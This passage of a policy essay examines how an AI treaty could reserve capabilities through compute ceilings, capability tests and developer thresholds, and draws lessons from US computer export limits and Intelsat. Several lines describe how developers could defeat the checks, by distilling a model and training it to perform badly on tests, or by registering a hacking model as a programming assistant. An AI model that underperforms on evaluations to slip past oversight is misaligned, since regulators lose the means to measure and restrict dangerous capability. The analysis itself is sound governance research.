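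Lines that reserve a kind of capability fail for programming, because the same task can be both ordinary and restricted. Banks and weather services routinely write software that spreads a calculation over thousands of machines, which is also one of the tasks on Anthropic's restricted list. A treaty that reserved general programming would close the largest established market for AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after release, according to the AI Futures Project. Leaving programming open, however, would give outside developers much of the capability the treaty was meant to reserve.

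### Why AI research usually comes last

People who want to release abilities in stages tend to put AI R&D automation at the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the basic reason in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. He wants to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and to have progress at a more regular pace instead. The argument for the order has four premises:

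1. AI research produces the improvements in every other field, and the algorithmic gains that erode a compute line.
2. A system that could do most of this research would make it much faster.
3. Outside developers with such a system could reach the abilities still on the list before states were ready to release them.
4. No other ability on the list has this effect, so states can safely release the others earlier.

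The dependence of other fields on AI research is the least disputed part, although more chips and better data also drive progress.

The evidence on speed is stronger than it was a year ago but hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains far larger than the rough doubling METR estimated in the company's pace of improvement. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code many times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish. OpenAI measured the success rates of its own agents.

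Even METR's central figure, a doubling of research speed, would matter for a treaty. If algorithmic efficiency now improves threefold a year, it would improve ninefold, and the time for a tenfold saving in compute would fall from about 25 months to 13. At the ends of METR's range, speedups of 1.3 and 3 times, that time would fall to 19 and 8 months. If states met once a year to correct a compute line, the compute needed for a given capability could fall almost tenfold between meetings.

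Whether outside developers could use automated AI research to race through the rest of the list depends on their chips. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Intology, a start-up that aims to automate R&D, used huge amounts of compute to beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a test of how well a system can carry out the later stages of training another model. If automated research still needs that much compute once the ability has spread, a cap on chips would restrain it, and AI research would not have to come last. The case for putting it last is strongest if AI systems learn to do good research with small experiments.

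The weakest claim is that other abilities can safely be released before AI research, because programming is part of AI R&D. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, but both tasks are largely software work and both belong to AI R&D. Each improvement in programming therefore gives outside developers some research automation that no state decided to release. Reserving AI research until last would then reserve only the skills that programming doesn't cover, mainly deciding what to try and judging whether a result means anything. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that programming ability doesn't yet bring these skills with it. Inspectors also have the worst tests for them.

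Drafters could respond by putting programming second to last, which would badly hurt ordinary business, or by restricting what people do with it. Under the second approach, a general AI programmer would be legal everywhere, but nobody outside the project could let it run experiments on large clusters without approval. Inspectors could enforce this where they already watch the chips. They would miss small experiments, so the scheme would still be vulnerable if research can be done with little compute.

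Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to Anthropic's restriction on grounds that apply more strongly to an exclusive project. In a thread that Willison quoted, he argued that a laboratory that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said Anthropic had done the reverse, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard's remedy would not stop the frontier from advancing for long, since a runner-up with access to the best model might overtake its maker, and he does not favour slowing down anyway. But his complaint about the imbalance still holds for an exclusive project, because if AI research is the last capability that states release, the project has sole use of it for longest and its lead grows throughout. A treaty could limit this by barring the project,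 too, from automating its research until it has made a safety case for doing so.

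## Combining the measures in one rule

A treaty could combine compute and tests in three ways. Inspectors know a run's compute before it begins, but compute tells them little about the model's abilities, which a test can measure only once the model exists. A run that exceeds the compute limit could therefore trigger a test, and the result would decide whether only the exclusive project may have the model. The treaty could instead reserve any model that exceeds either limit, or only models that exceed both.

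### How often each rule errs

Any such rule will open some dangerous models to outside developers and reserve some harmless ones. The table compares the rules using invented rates. A compute line flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A lower compute threshold, used only to pick models for testing, flags 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. The comparison assumes that errors in the measures are independent.

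| Rule | Dangerous models opened | Harmless models reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 30% | 20% |
| Test alone, applied to every model | 20% | 10% |
| Low compute figure triggers a test, which decides | 24% | 5% |
| Either measure is enough | 6% | 28% |
| Both are required | 44% | 2% |

A rule that reserves a model only if it exceeds both thresholds leaves dangerous models open most often, while a rule that reserves a model if it exceeds either one reserves harmless models most often. Using a compute trigger to decide which models to test also reserves only models that exceed both thresholds. It does much better here only because its compute threshold is lower, which means inspectors have to test half of all harmless models.

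The 6% in the fourth row is probably unachievable. To apply an either-or rule fully, inspectors would have to test every model below the compute line, and nobody has the staff for that. The two measures' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A developer who distils a stronger model to save compute, then trains the result to do badly on tests, defeats both measures.

Reserving a harmless model by mistake is also easier to correct than allowing a dangerous one. States can lift the restriction when they next raise the line, but they cannot recall a model after its developer has published the weights. This is a reason to lean towards a rule that reserves a model if it crosses the line on either measure, and to give developers a way to contest the result.

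### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has a roughly similar rule, which determines who must take precautions but doesn't prohibit anything. The rule classifies some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

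The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The second is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission weighs criteria listed in an annex, such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

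A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and with the notification it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk. The argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

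The compute figure therefore determines who has the burden of proof. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must show that its model is harmless, and below it, the Commission must show that the model is dangerous. This burden can decide the outcome when tests are imprecise. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, so neither side could have proved whether it was above or below a 20-hour threshold. Under a European-style rule, the developer would lose such a dispute if the model was above the compute figure and win if it was below.

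Under a reserved line, a developer would need a decision on its rebuttal before training, when there is no model to test. The European procedure has a milder form of this problem because, as Orrick notes, notification may be due before training ends. A treaty that copied the right of rebuttal would have to accept forecasts as evidence, with safety margins to allow for error.

The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 includes that summer's amendments to the Act and still sets the threshold at 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a run just under the threshold had about nine times as much effective compute in mid-2026 as in mid-2024.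 It is less clear whether any provider has rebutted the presumption or whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, so there is little evidence yet on how well either correction works.

The updating clause's purpose would also be wrong for a reserved line. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models as the state of the art moves on. A threshold tied to the frontier rises whenever somebody builds a stronger model. Under an exclusive project, each advance by the project would therefore open new capability to outside developers, with no evidence that the newly opened range was safe.

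### American figures and money tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set the lower biological threshold that Hooker criticised. Compute alone determined whether developers had to report a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025).

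California kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one must publish a basic report on it and disclose serious incidents. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

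Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same two figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first of them to require yearly independent audits. From January 2027, the Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration duty, but it is the closest any of these laws comes to a condition on development itself.

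| Rule | Compute figure | Money test | How the figure can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | None | The Commission amends it by delegated act |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | The legislature amends it, after yearly advice from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | The legislature amends it; yearly reports from 2029 may recommend changes |

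The revenue test makes sense for paperwork requirements, because small firms can least afford them. In a reserved line, it would exempt dangerous models for a reason unrelated to danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a model of any size and still escape the heavier rules. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

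Two other bills use the same two thresholds, but one joins them with "and" and the other with "or". SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. A separate Illinois bill defines a frontier model as one that exceeds either figure. At the 2024 rental price used in the earlier cost table, $100 million paid for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Illinois rule would have started at that level and the Californian one at 10^26.

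If cheaper chips double the computation a dollar buys every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP about four years later. If the rule required both measures, the threshold would have risen to that level without any vote. If either measure were enough, the threshold would have stopped rising at 10^26 FLOP. States that want to decide each increase themselves should therefore avoid a cost test in a rule that requires both measures.

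### Who may change the American figures

An early version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature to address opposition. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped coverage of models below the compute threshold. Each change narrowed the law or made it harder to update. This is only one bill, but developers facing an outright ban would have stronger reasons to press for such changes.

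The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until June 2026. The department can recommend a new figure but not adopt one. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether the department can persuade the legislature each time the figure needs updating. Illinois's emergency management agency has a similar advisory role. The later sections of the bill that the state Senate passed, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, give no agency power over either figure.

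SB 53 also lists criteria the department must weigh, and they would suit a treaty. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the definition covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets all three criteria fairly well, while capability tests do badly on at least the first. The department must also weigh thresholds in international standards and federal law, so a threshold set by treaty could eventually influence California's.

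None of these laws sets an official pass mark. Under the California and Illinois laws, developers define their own capability thresholds, and the Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. Nobody has yet tried the rule in which compute triggers a test and a public body imposes a ban based on the result.

### Attaching the rule to the developer

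In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of using model thresholds as the main trigger. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an example and note that a law could instead use spending on compute, or combine spending with a model threshold.

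One argument for basing the rule on a company's size and spending starts from a case like GPT-5's. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company's size and spending change more slowly than its models do, so legislators would have to update the rule less often. Regulators would also not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

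Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument against capability triggers matters more for a reserved line. If a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have an incentive not to look for those properties, and the public currently depends on them to look. A spending trigger removes that incentive because the company is covered whatever it finds. It also lets regulators address risks that no measurement of a model would reveal, such as a badly guarded algorithmic secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug already shipped to pharmacies seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does.

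They expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts already look through such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. That answer is weaker for a treaty, because a court in one country may be unable to examine a company's affiliates in another. A treaty would also have to cover government laboratories, which the Illinois Act leaves out by defining a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body.

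Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they concede that they have no very good answer for those developers. A spending threshold can't replace a reserved line, because the line exists partly to stop this spread. Even under a ban on spending more than $1 billion, a company could cross a 10^27 FLOP line by late 2026, when renting the chips for such a run would cost about $700 million if costs fall at the rate used above.

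A developer threshold could still determine who is inspected. Developers that spend more than a set amount would have to open their experiments, small models and security to inspection, while compute and tests would continue to define what nobody outside the project may build. This would cover the exploratory research that the European compute count leaves out. It would also fit institutions that American officials are considering. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is looking at a self-regulatory body for AI, and that one proposal would make its rules legally binding on all frontier developers.

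### An illustration with three models

The lines, models and figures below are invented, and the spacing of the lines is not a recommendation. Suppose a treaty combines the measures as follows. Outside developers may not train above a compute ceiling. Inspectors test each model trained using between a tenth of the ceiling and all of it, and reserve the model if its 50% time horizon reaches a set threshold. The treaty also reserves certain kinds of capability in models of any size.

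| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| Testing starts at | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Time horizon that reserves a model | 8 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
| Reserved kinds | AI research, cyberattack | AI research, cyberattack | AI research |

One company distils a small but capable model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model has a horizon of 50 hours. Another plans to use outdated methods to train a large general model, which would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP and have a horizon of only 5 hours. A third trains a hacking model using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It has a horizon of 6 hours on general tasks but is expert at breaking into computer networks.

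| Model | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small but capable | Reserved after a test | Open, untested | Open, untested |
| Large but weak | Reserved by the ceiling | Open after a test | Open, untested |
| Hacking | Reserved as a kind | Reserved as a kind | Open, because states have released the kind |

The worst mistake is failing to test the small model under Line 2. Its 50-hour horizon is above the 40-hour mark, but raising the ceiling also raised the testing threshold. States could avoid this by raising the ceiling and leaving the testing threshold at 10^25 FLOP, though this would require many more tests. The fix would not last, because with sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, a developer could reach the same ability a year later with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the testing threshold.

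A developer threshold would help here by requiring every company above a spending limit to submit all its models, whatever their size. Inspectors would then test small models built by large companies, such as o1-mini, but they would still miss a small model that a start-up had distilled from a commercially available product.

The large model under Line 1 shows the opposite error: the ceiling blocks it even though it would have fallen well short of the 8-hour mark. A right of rebuttal could exempt it, but the developer would have to make its case before training, using results from smaller runs. If inspectors accepted weak evidence in such cases, they would eventually approve a strong model by mistake.

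The hacking model stays reserved under Lines 1 and 2 only if inspectors know it is a hacking model. It is too small for the general test, and its training data are mostly ordinary code, so its developer could register it as a programming assistant. Requiring a hacking test for every model trained mainly on code would mean testing thousands of harmless tools, and a developer could still avoid the test by adding enough other text to the training data.

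The treaty's lines also apply to each model separately. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a capable agent without dangerous knowledge and a much weaker model with that knowledge together create a risk that neither creates alone. Under Line 2, an outside developer could legally offer an agent with a 30-hour horizon, and a customer could connect it to a hacking tool just below the mark for cyberattack. Inspectors who oversee whole companies might notice the combination if one developer owned both, but not if the customer bought them from different developers.

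## Two earlier lines that were moved in steps: computer exports and satellite telephony

No state has raised a reserved line for AI, so evidence on what happens once a line starts to move has to come from other technologies. From 1992 the United States limited the speed of the computers its companies could sell to some countries without a licence, and by 2002 it had raised that limit almost a thousandfold. Intelsat, whose voting rules MacAskill takes as a model for his draft treaty, began with a near-monopoly on international satellite communications, and its members gradually let rivals in.

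### The American limits on computer exports

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers to communist countries because such machines help to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes how these controls became harder to maintain in the 1980s, when companies began selling personal computers by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT, and concentrated on supercomputers, which came mainly from the United States and Japan. The two governments at first restricted a list of about ten named machines. Manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary, and in 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195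 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware alone, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled, so an exporter could work out in advance whether a machine needed a licence. An MTOPS limit applied to speed, whereas a training-compute line limits total computation, so a computer below the MTOPS limit could often do the same job as one above it, only more slowly.

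The table shows the limit for civilian buyers. Its figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, and *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit | Months since the previous announcement |
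|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – | – |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | 7.7 | 30 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 | 22 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 45 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 12 |

From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Companies could sell to Western Europe and Japan without a licence, while sales to Iran, Iraq and North Korea were practically forbidden. The table's limits from 1995 onwards are those for "Tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel (Johnson 2000, Senate testimony for GAO). Military buyers in these countries faced a lower limit, initially 2,000 MTOPS, until the government merged the two limits in 2000.

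The increases came in two bursts. The government made only one change between early 1994 and the middle of 1999, then made five in the next two and a half years, which together raised the limit 27-fold. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months. They observed that officials tended to put reviews off until industry pressure had built up, and the pattern after 1996 fits that description.

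### The waiting period and the band below the limit

Congress slowed the process in November 1997, after reports that American computers had reached weapons laboratories. Russia had obtained 16 IBM machines for a nuclear weapons centre by evading the licence rules, and a Sun Microsystems computer had turned up at a Chinese military research institute. Under the new law, which McLoughlin and Fergusson describe, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the threshold, but the change took effect only six months after he sent Congress a written justification.

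Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, a civilian sale was legal unless an official stopped it. This is close to the monitored band in the AI proposals. The width of such a band can also change without anyone planning it. In August 1999 the licence limit for civilian buyers rose immediately to 12,300 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), but the notification figure stayed at 2,000 until the following February. For those six months the band was more than twice as wide as before.

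The waiting period did not stop any increase. The notification level announced in February 2000 took effect on 14 August, the same month the government announced the next increase. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the wait kept the August changes from coming fully into force until the next fiscal year. Because the wait was six months and increases came about every six months, Congress received the justification for one increase before it could see the effect of the previous one. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. President Clinton sent Congress his next report on 19 January 2001, the day before he left office, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security the new notification level took effect on 20 March.

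Because the 1997 law stated its requirements in MTOPS, it also prevented the executive branch from dropping the unit when experts lost confidence in it, which its drafters probably did not intend. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the law required it. That December, American negotiators rejected a European Union proposal to abolish the unit internationally, partly for the same reason. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

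The change came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which member countries coordinate export controls. In December 2005 its members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long and expresses the result in weighted trillions of operations a second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added this measure to American rules on 24 April 2006 and removed the section of the regulations devoted to high-performance computers. GAO (2006) notes that the President had set a new limit and a new formula together that February. Changing both at once makes it harder for a legislature to tell how much of the change comes from each, and an AI treaty that changed its counting rule and its limit at the same meeting would have the same problem.

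### A lower and an upper bound

The 1995 Stanford study tried to replace bargaining over the limit with a repeatable method. It started from the premise that export controls make sense only if some problems important to national security require very fast computers, some hostile countries can use the answers, and governments can control the machines. Any of these conditions can fail, and the study used the first and third to set bounds on the limit.

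The lower bound, A, is the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries can get whatever the controls are. Let U be the fastest machine that governments cannot stop from spreading, and F the fastest that the countries of concern make or already own. Then

A = max(U, F)

Whether a machine belongs in U depends on its size, how many are made, how many dealers sell it and how easily an owner can add processors. Goodman and colleagues allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. A limit below A burdens companies without stopping determined buyers.

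The upper bound comes from what the computers are for. Each worrying use i has a minimum speed, r_i, below which the work takes too long to be useful. To estimate it, the researchers asked people who did the work what the smallest adequate machine would be. If r is the smallest of these minimum speeds that still lies above A, the limit L should satisfy

A ≤ L < r

A rises as ordinary computers improve, while each r_i falls as programmers find better methods. When A passes the minimum speed of one use, controls can no longer prevent that use, and L can move up to protect the next one. Once A passes the minimum speed of the last use worth protecting, no value of L is both enforceable and useful. For example, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by about 2000 a mass-produced Pentium multiprocessor was roughly four times as fast.

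For mid-1995 the study put A at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It found a group of weapons research and design uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and cruise missile defence, starting at about 10,000. The limit at the time was 1,500, so by this estimate it covered machines that the government could not effectively control. In October 1995 President Clinton announced new limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, which was at the top of the permitted range, and 2,000 for military buyers, which was still below the bottom of it.

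The study forecast that A would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, uncontrollable computers would pass the start of one group of uses within two years and the start of the other before 2000. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 until 1999. In a follow-up for the same two departments, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly hard to name any use that was vital, likely to be pursued by a hostile country and dependent on machines that governments could still control.

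Within the range, a cautious government would set L close to A to control whatever it can, while one that wants to help its industry would set L just under r, which protects the same uses and frees more sales. Goodman and colleagues also suggested looking at the market and setting the limit above a speed at which many computers sell but below one at which many worrying uses begin. They warned that such a point may not exist.

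### What the auditors found

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised both the study and the 1996 increases that relied on it. It said the research had significant limitations, lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and did not assess how countries of concern could use them. The researchers' own account partly supports this criticism. They had about three months, did not complete a comprehensive review of uses, and called their view that most of these uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines a conjecture. But GAO mostly criticised the inputs, and the method can still be sound when the inputs are poor.

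The government gave weaker justifications for later increases. GAO reported in 2000 that it could not assess the 1999 limits because the government had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined. The lower bound depends on the same terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the justification for the January 2001 increase did not address all the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers or their effect on national security, though the law required both.

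The best-documented case is the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House justified it with a forecast that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server and several others had no plans to. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply because, officials said, industry had made its case informally. The market at stake was also small, since in 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

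The report to Congress barely addressed the upper bound. GAO found that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. That speed is about a nineteenth of the limit the President chose a few months later. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the figure on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. In the study's terms, the administration had set L from an incorrect estimate of A.

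### Linked processors

The State Department accepted several of GAO's points but still defended the increase, because users could link ordinary computers into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer. The MTOPS limit applied to each machine sold. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 at the top of that range had a combined rating of 192,000, slightly above the limit, although none needed a licence. MTOPS also did not measure how quickly a machine fetches data from memory or how fast its processors exchange results, which largely determine how well a cluster works.

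Officials disagreed about how well clusters could replace supercomputers. In December 2000, GAO had called the controls ineffective because of clustering. Yet in 2002 it argued that clusters were slower and harder to run, since operators without a manufacturer's software had to do much of the work by hand. It said the higher limit spared hostile countries this trouble. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis also found that clusters did not match supercomputers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the relevant work and that the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to networks of ordinary workstations. Within the Defense Department, two offices thought clustering had made all the controls ineffective, while two agencies thought the obstacles to clustering were still significant.

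The lower bound depends on how this dispute is resolved. If A covers only single machines on sale in 2002, the limit was far above it and the increase was premature. If A covers what a competent team could build from unrestricted parts, the two bounds had probably crossed already, and any limit in MTOPS would have delayed hostile countries without stopping them. The 1995 study acknowledged that it had given clustering little attention, and GAO had no measurement that would have settled the dispute either.

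### Who asked, who decided and how long it took

Pressure for increases came mostly from manufacturers and export-promotion officials. In September 1993 an interdepartmental committee on trade promotion proposed raising the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would agree only to 1,500, and the new rule appeared in February 1994, five months after the proposal. The administration began its next review in February 1995, Clinton announced the result that October, and the rule appeared in January 1996, eleven months after the review began.

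The 2002 increase took about seven months. An alliance of computer companies wrote to the government in August 2001, the President announced the change on 2 January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March. Commerce denied that the letter alone had prompted the increase, pointing out that most Wassenaar members wanted to end computer controls. Commerce and Defense officials had confirmed to GAO that the letter started the formal process.

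The President made each decision, and Commerce wrote it into regulation. Other countries had less say over time. Japan had held the limit down in 1993, but in 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 while the other Wassenaar members' controls started at 28,000, and some of them complained. Commerce answered that the formal American threshold still matched theirs and that the higher figure was only a licence exception, though this made little difference to a buyer. The other members then adopted the American figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States raised its formal threshold to 190,000 in December 2003 to implement a change Wassenaar had agreed a year earlier.

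The government never lowered the limit in the period the table covers. Congress tightened the rules in 1997 by adding checks but left the licence limits unchanged. In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox proposed lowering the levels for China if it refused to let American inspectors see how buyers were using the machines. Clinton raised them two months later. In early 2002 about 700 inspections in China were still outstanding, and the Chinese government was setting their schedule.

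When the clustering problem arose again with AI chips, the American government lowered the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the October 2023 export rules cut one performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, probably because officials feared that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips.

### Opening satellite telephony to rivals

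Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* recounts that 85 nations formed Intelsat in 1971 as a treaty organisation to run a global satellite system and guarantee service to every country. According to the OECD in 1996, most of Intelsat's shareholders were national telephone operators, which also controlled the domestic networks that any rival would need to reach its customers.

The treaty let members use other satellite systems for international services, but Article XIV(d) required them to consult Intelsat first, to make sure that the other system was technically compatible and would not cause Intelsat significant economic harm. This duty covered telegraphy, fax, television relays and leased circuits as well as telephone calls, because the treaty defined all of these as public telecommunications services (treaty text published by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

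For years the United States supported a single global satellite system, Intelsat. Private companies then applied to launch their own satellites, and on 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate systems. He limited them to selling or leasing capacity for private communications that did not connect to the public switched networks, which carry ordinary telephone calls, and required at least one foreign government to authorise each system and join the consultation. A bank could lease a satellite link between its offices in two countries, but a telephone company could not send its customers' calls over it.

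The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (Federal Communications Commission), applied the policy eight months later, in July 1985, and conditionally granted three applications. Intelsat had claimed that the newcomers would cause it significant financial harm. According to Goldschmidt's *The Entry of New Satellite Carriers in International Telecommunications*, the applicants replied that they would serve new customers and leave Intelsat's business intact. The FCC concluded that the ban on public connections protected Intelsat's revenue from switched services well enough. Like the executive branch, it accepted that some calls might get around the ban. The executive branch had conceded that no regime could be "air-tight" but thought the restriction would hold because foreign telephone authorities would police the companies operating in their countries.

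By 1996 the ban had become a cap. An FCC order that year authorised a company to carry traffic on several rival satellites, but limited the number of circuits in line with American policy and the consultations under Article XIV(d). Both changes, from monopoly to private links and from a ban to a cap, loosened the rule. The more general lesson for AI is that when a line reserves a kind of capability, regulators need not release it all at once. They can first allow a fixed quantity of it and then raise the quantity.

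The test of economic harm applied to satellites but not to the undersea cables that were taking the same traffic, and this weakness became more serious as the test loosened. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, told Congress in 1997 that the international satellite organisations saw new satellite systems and cables together as enough of a threat to consider restructuring. It was hard to tell how much of Intelsat's trouble came from the companies that the test covered. Intelsat was later privatised, which left little of the treaty organisation income that the test was written to protect.

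### Where the comparison with AI fails

The export limits restricted who could buy computers but left American companies free to build them at any speed, whereas a reserved line would restrict who may build the AI models it covers. The Chinese institute's machine went back to the United States in November 1997, the year of its sale, and Russia eventually moved the IBM computers out of its weapons centre. Because computers can be counted, a government that allowed exports of machines that were too fast could at least try to find them, but nobody can bring back a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them.

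Linking processors together weakened the MTOPS limits, but it would not weaken a training-compute line in the same way, because a FLOP total counts every chip used in a run. The comparison fits limits on individual chips better, as the 2023 rule shows. A FLOP total has other gaps, such as distillation and heavy use of compute at run time. Like clustering, these let developers use permitted parts to get a result that the limit was meant to reserve.

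The two-bound method can be applied to AI, but its upper bound is much harder to find. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers which computer they had used to design an aircraft. For AI, nobody can find out how much training compute an ability needs until a developer has built a model with that ability, and the estimates change quickly afterwards. The minimum speed that a supercomputer application needed fell slowly as programs improved, while the lower bound rose fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given AI ability by perhaps threefold a year, so the upper bound falls towards a rising lower bound.

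A hidden group with 16 chips needs 7.5 years to reach an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today if only algorithms improve, by threefold a year, as in the earlier table. It needs 5.8 years if its budget also buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years. At that point no compute line could both be enforced and reserve the ability. Raising the limit as the lower bound rose was the right response for computers, but an AI line that protects the same ability has to fall while the lower bound rises. States would therefore sometimes have to lower the number. The American government never lowered its computer limit in the seven changes it made from 1993 to 2002.

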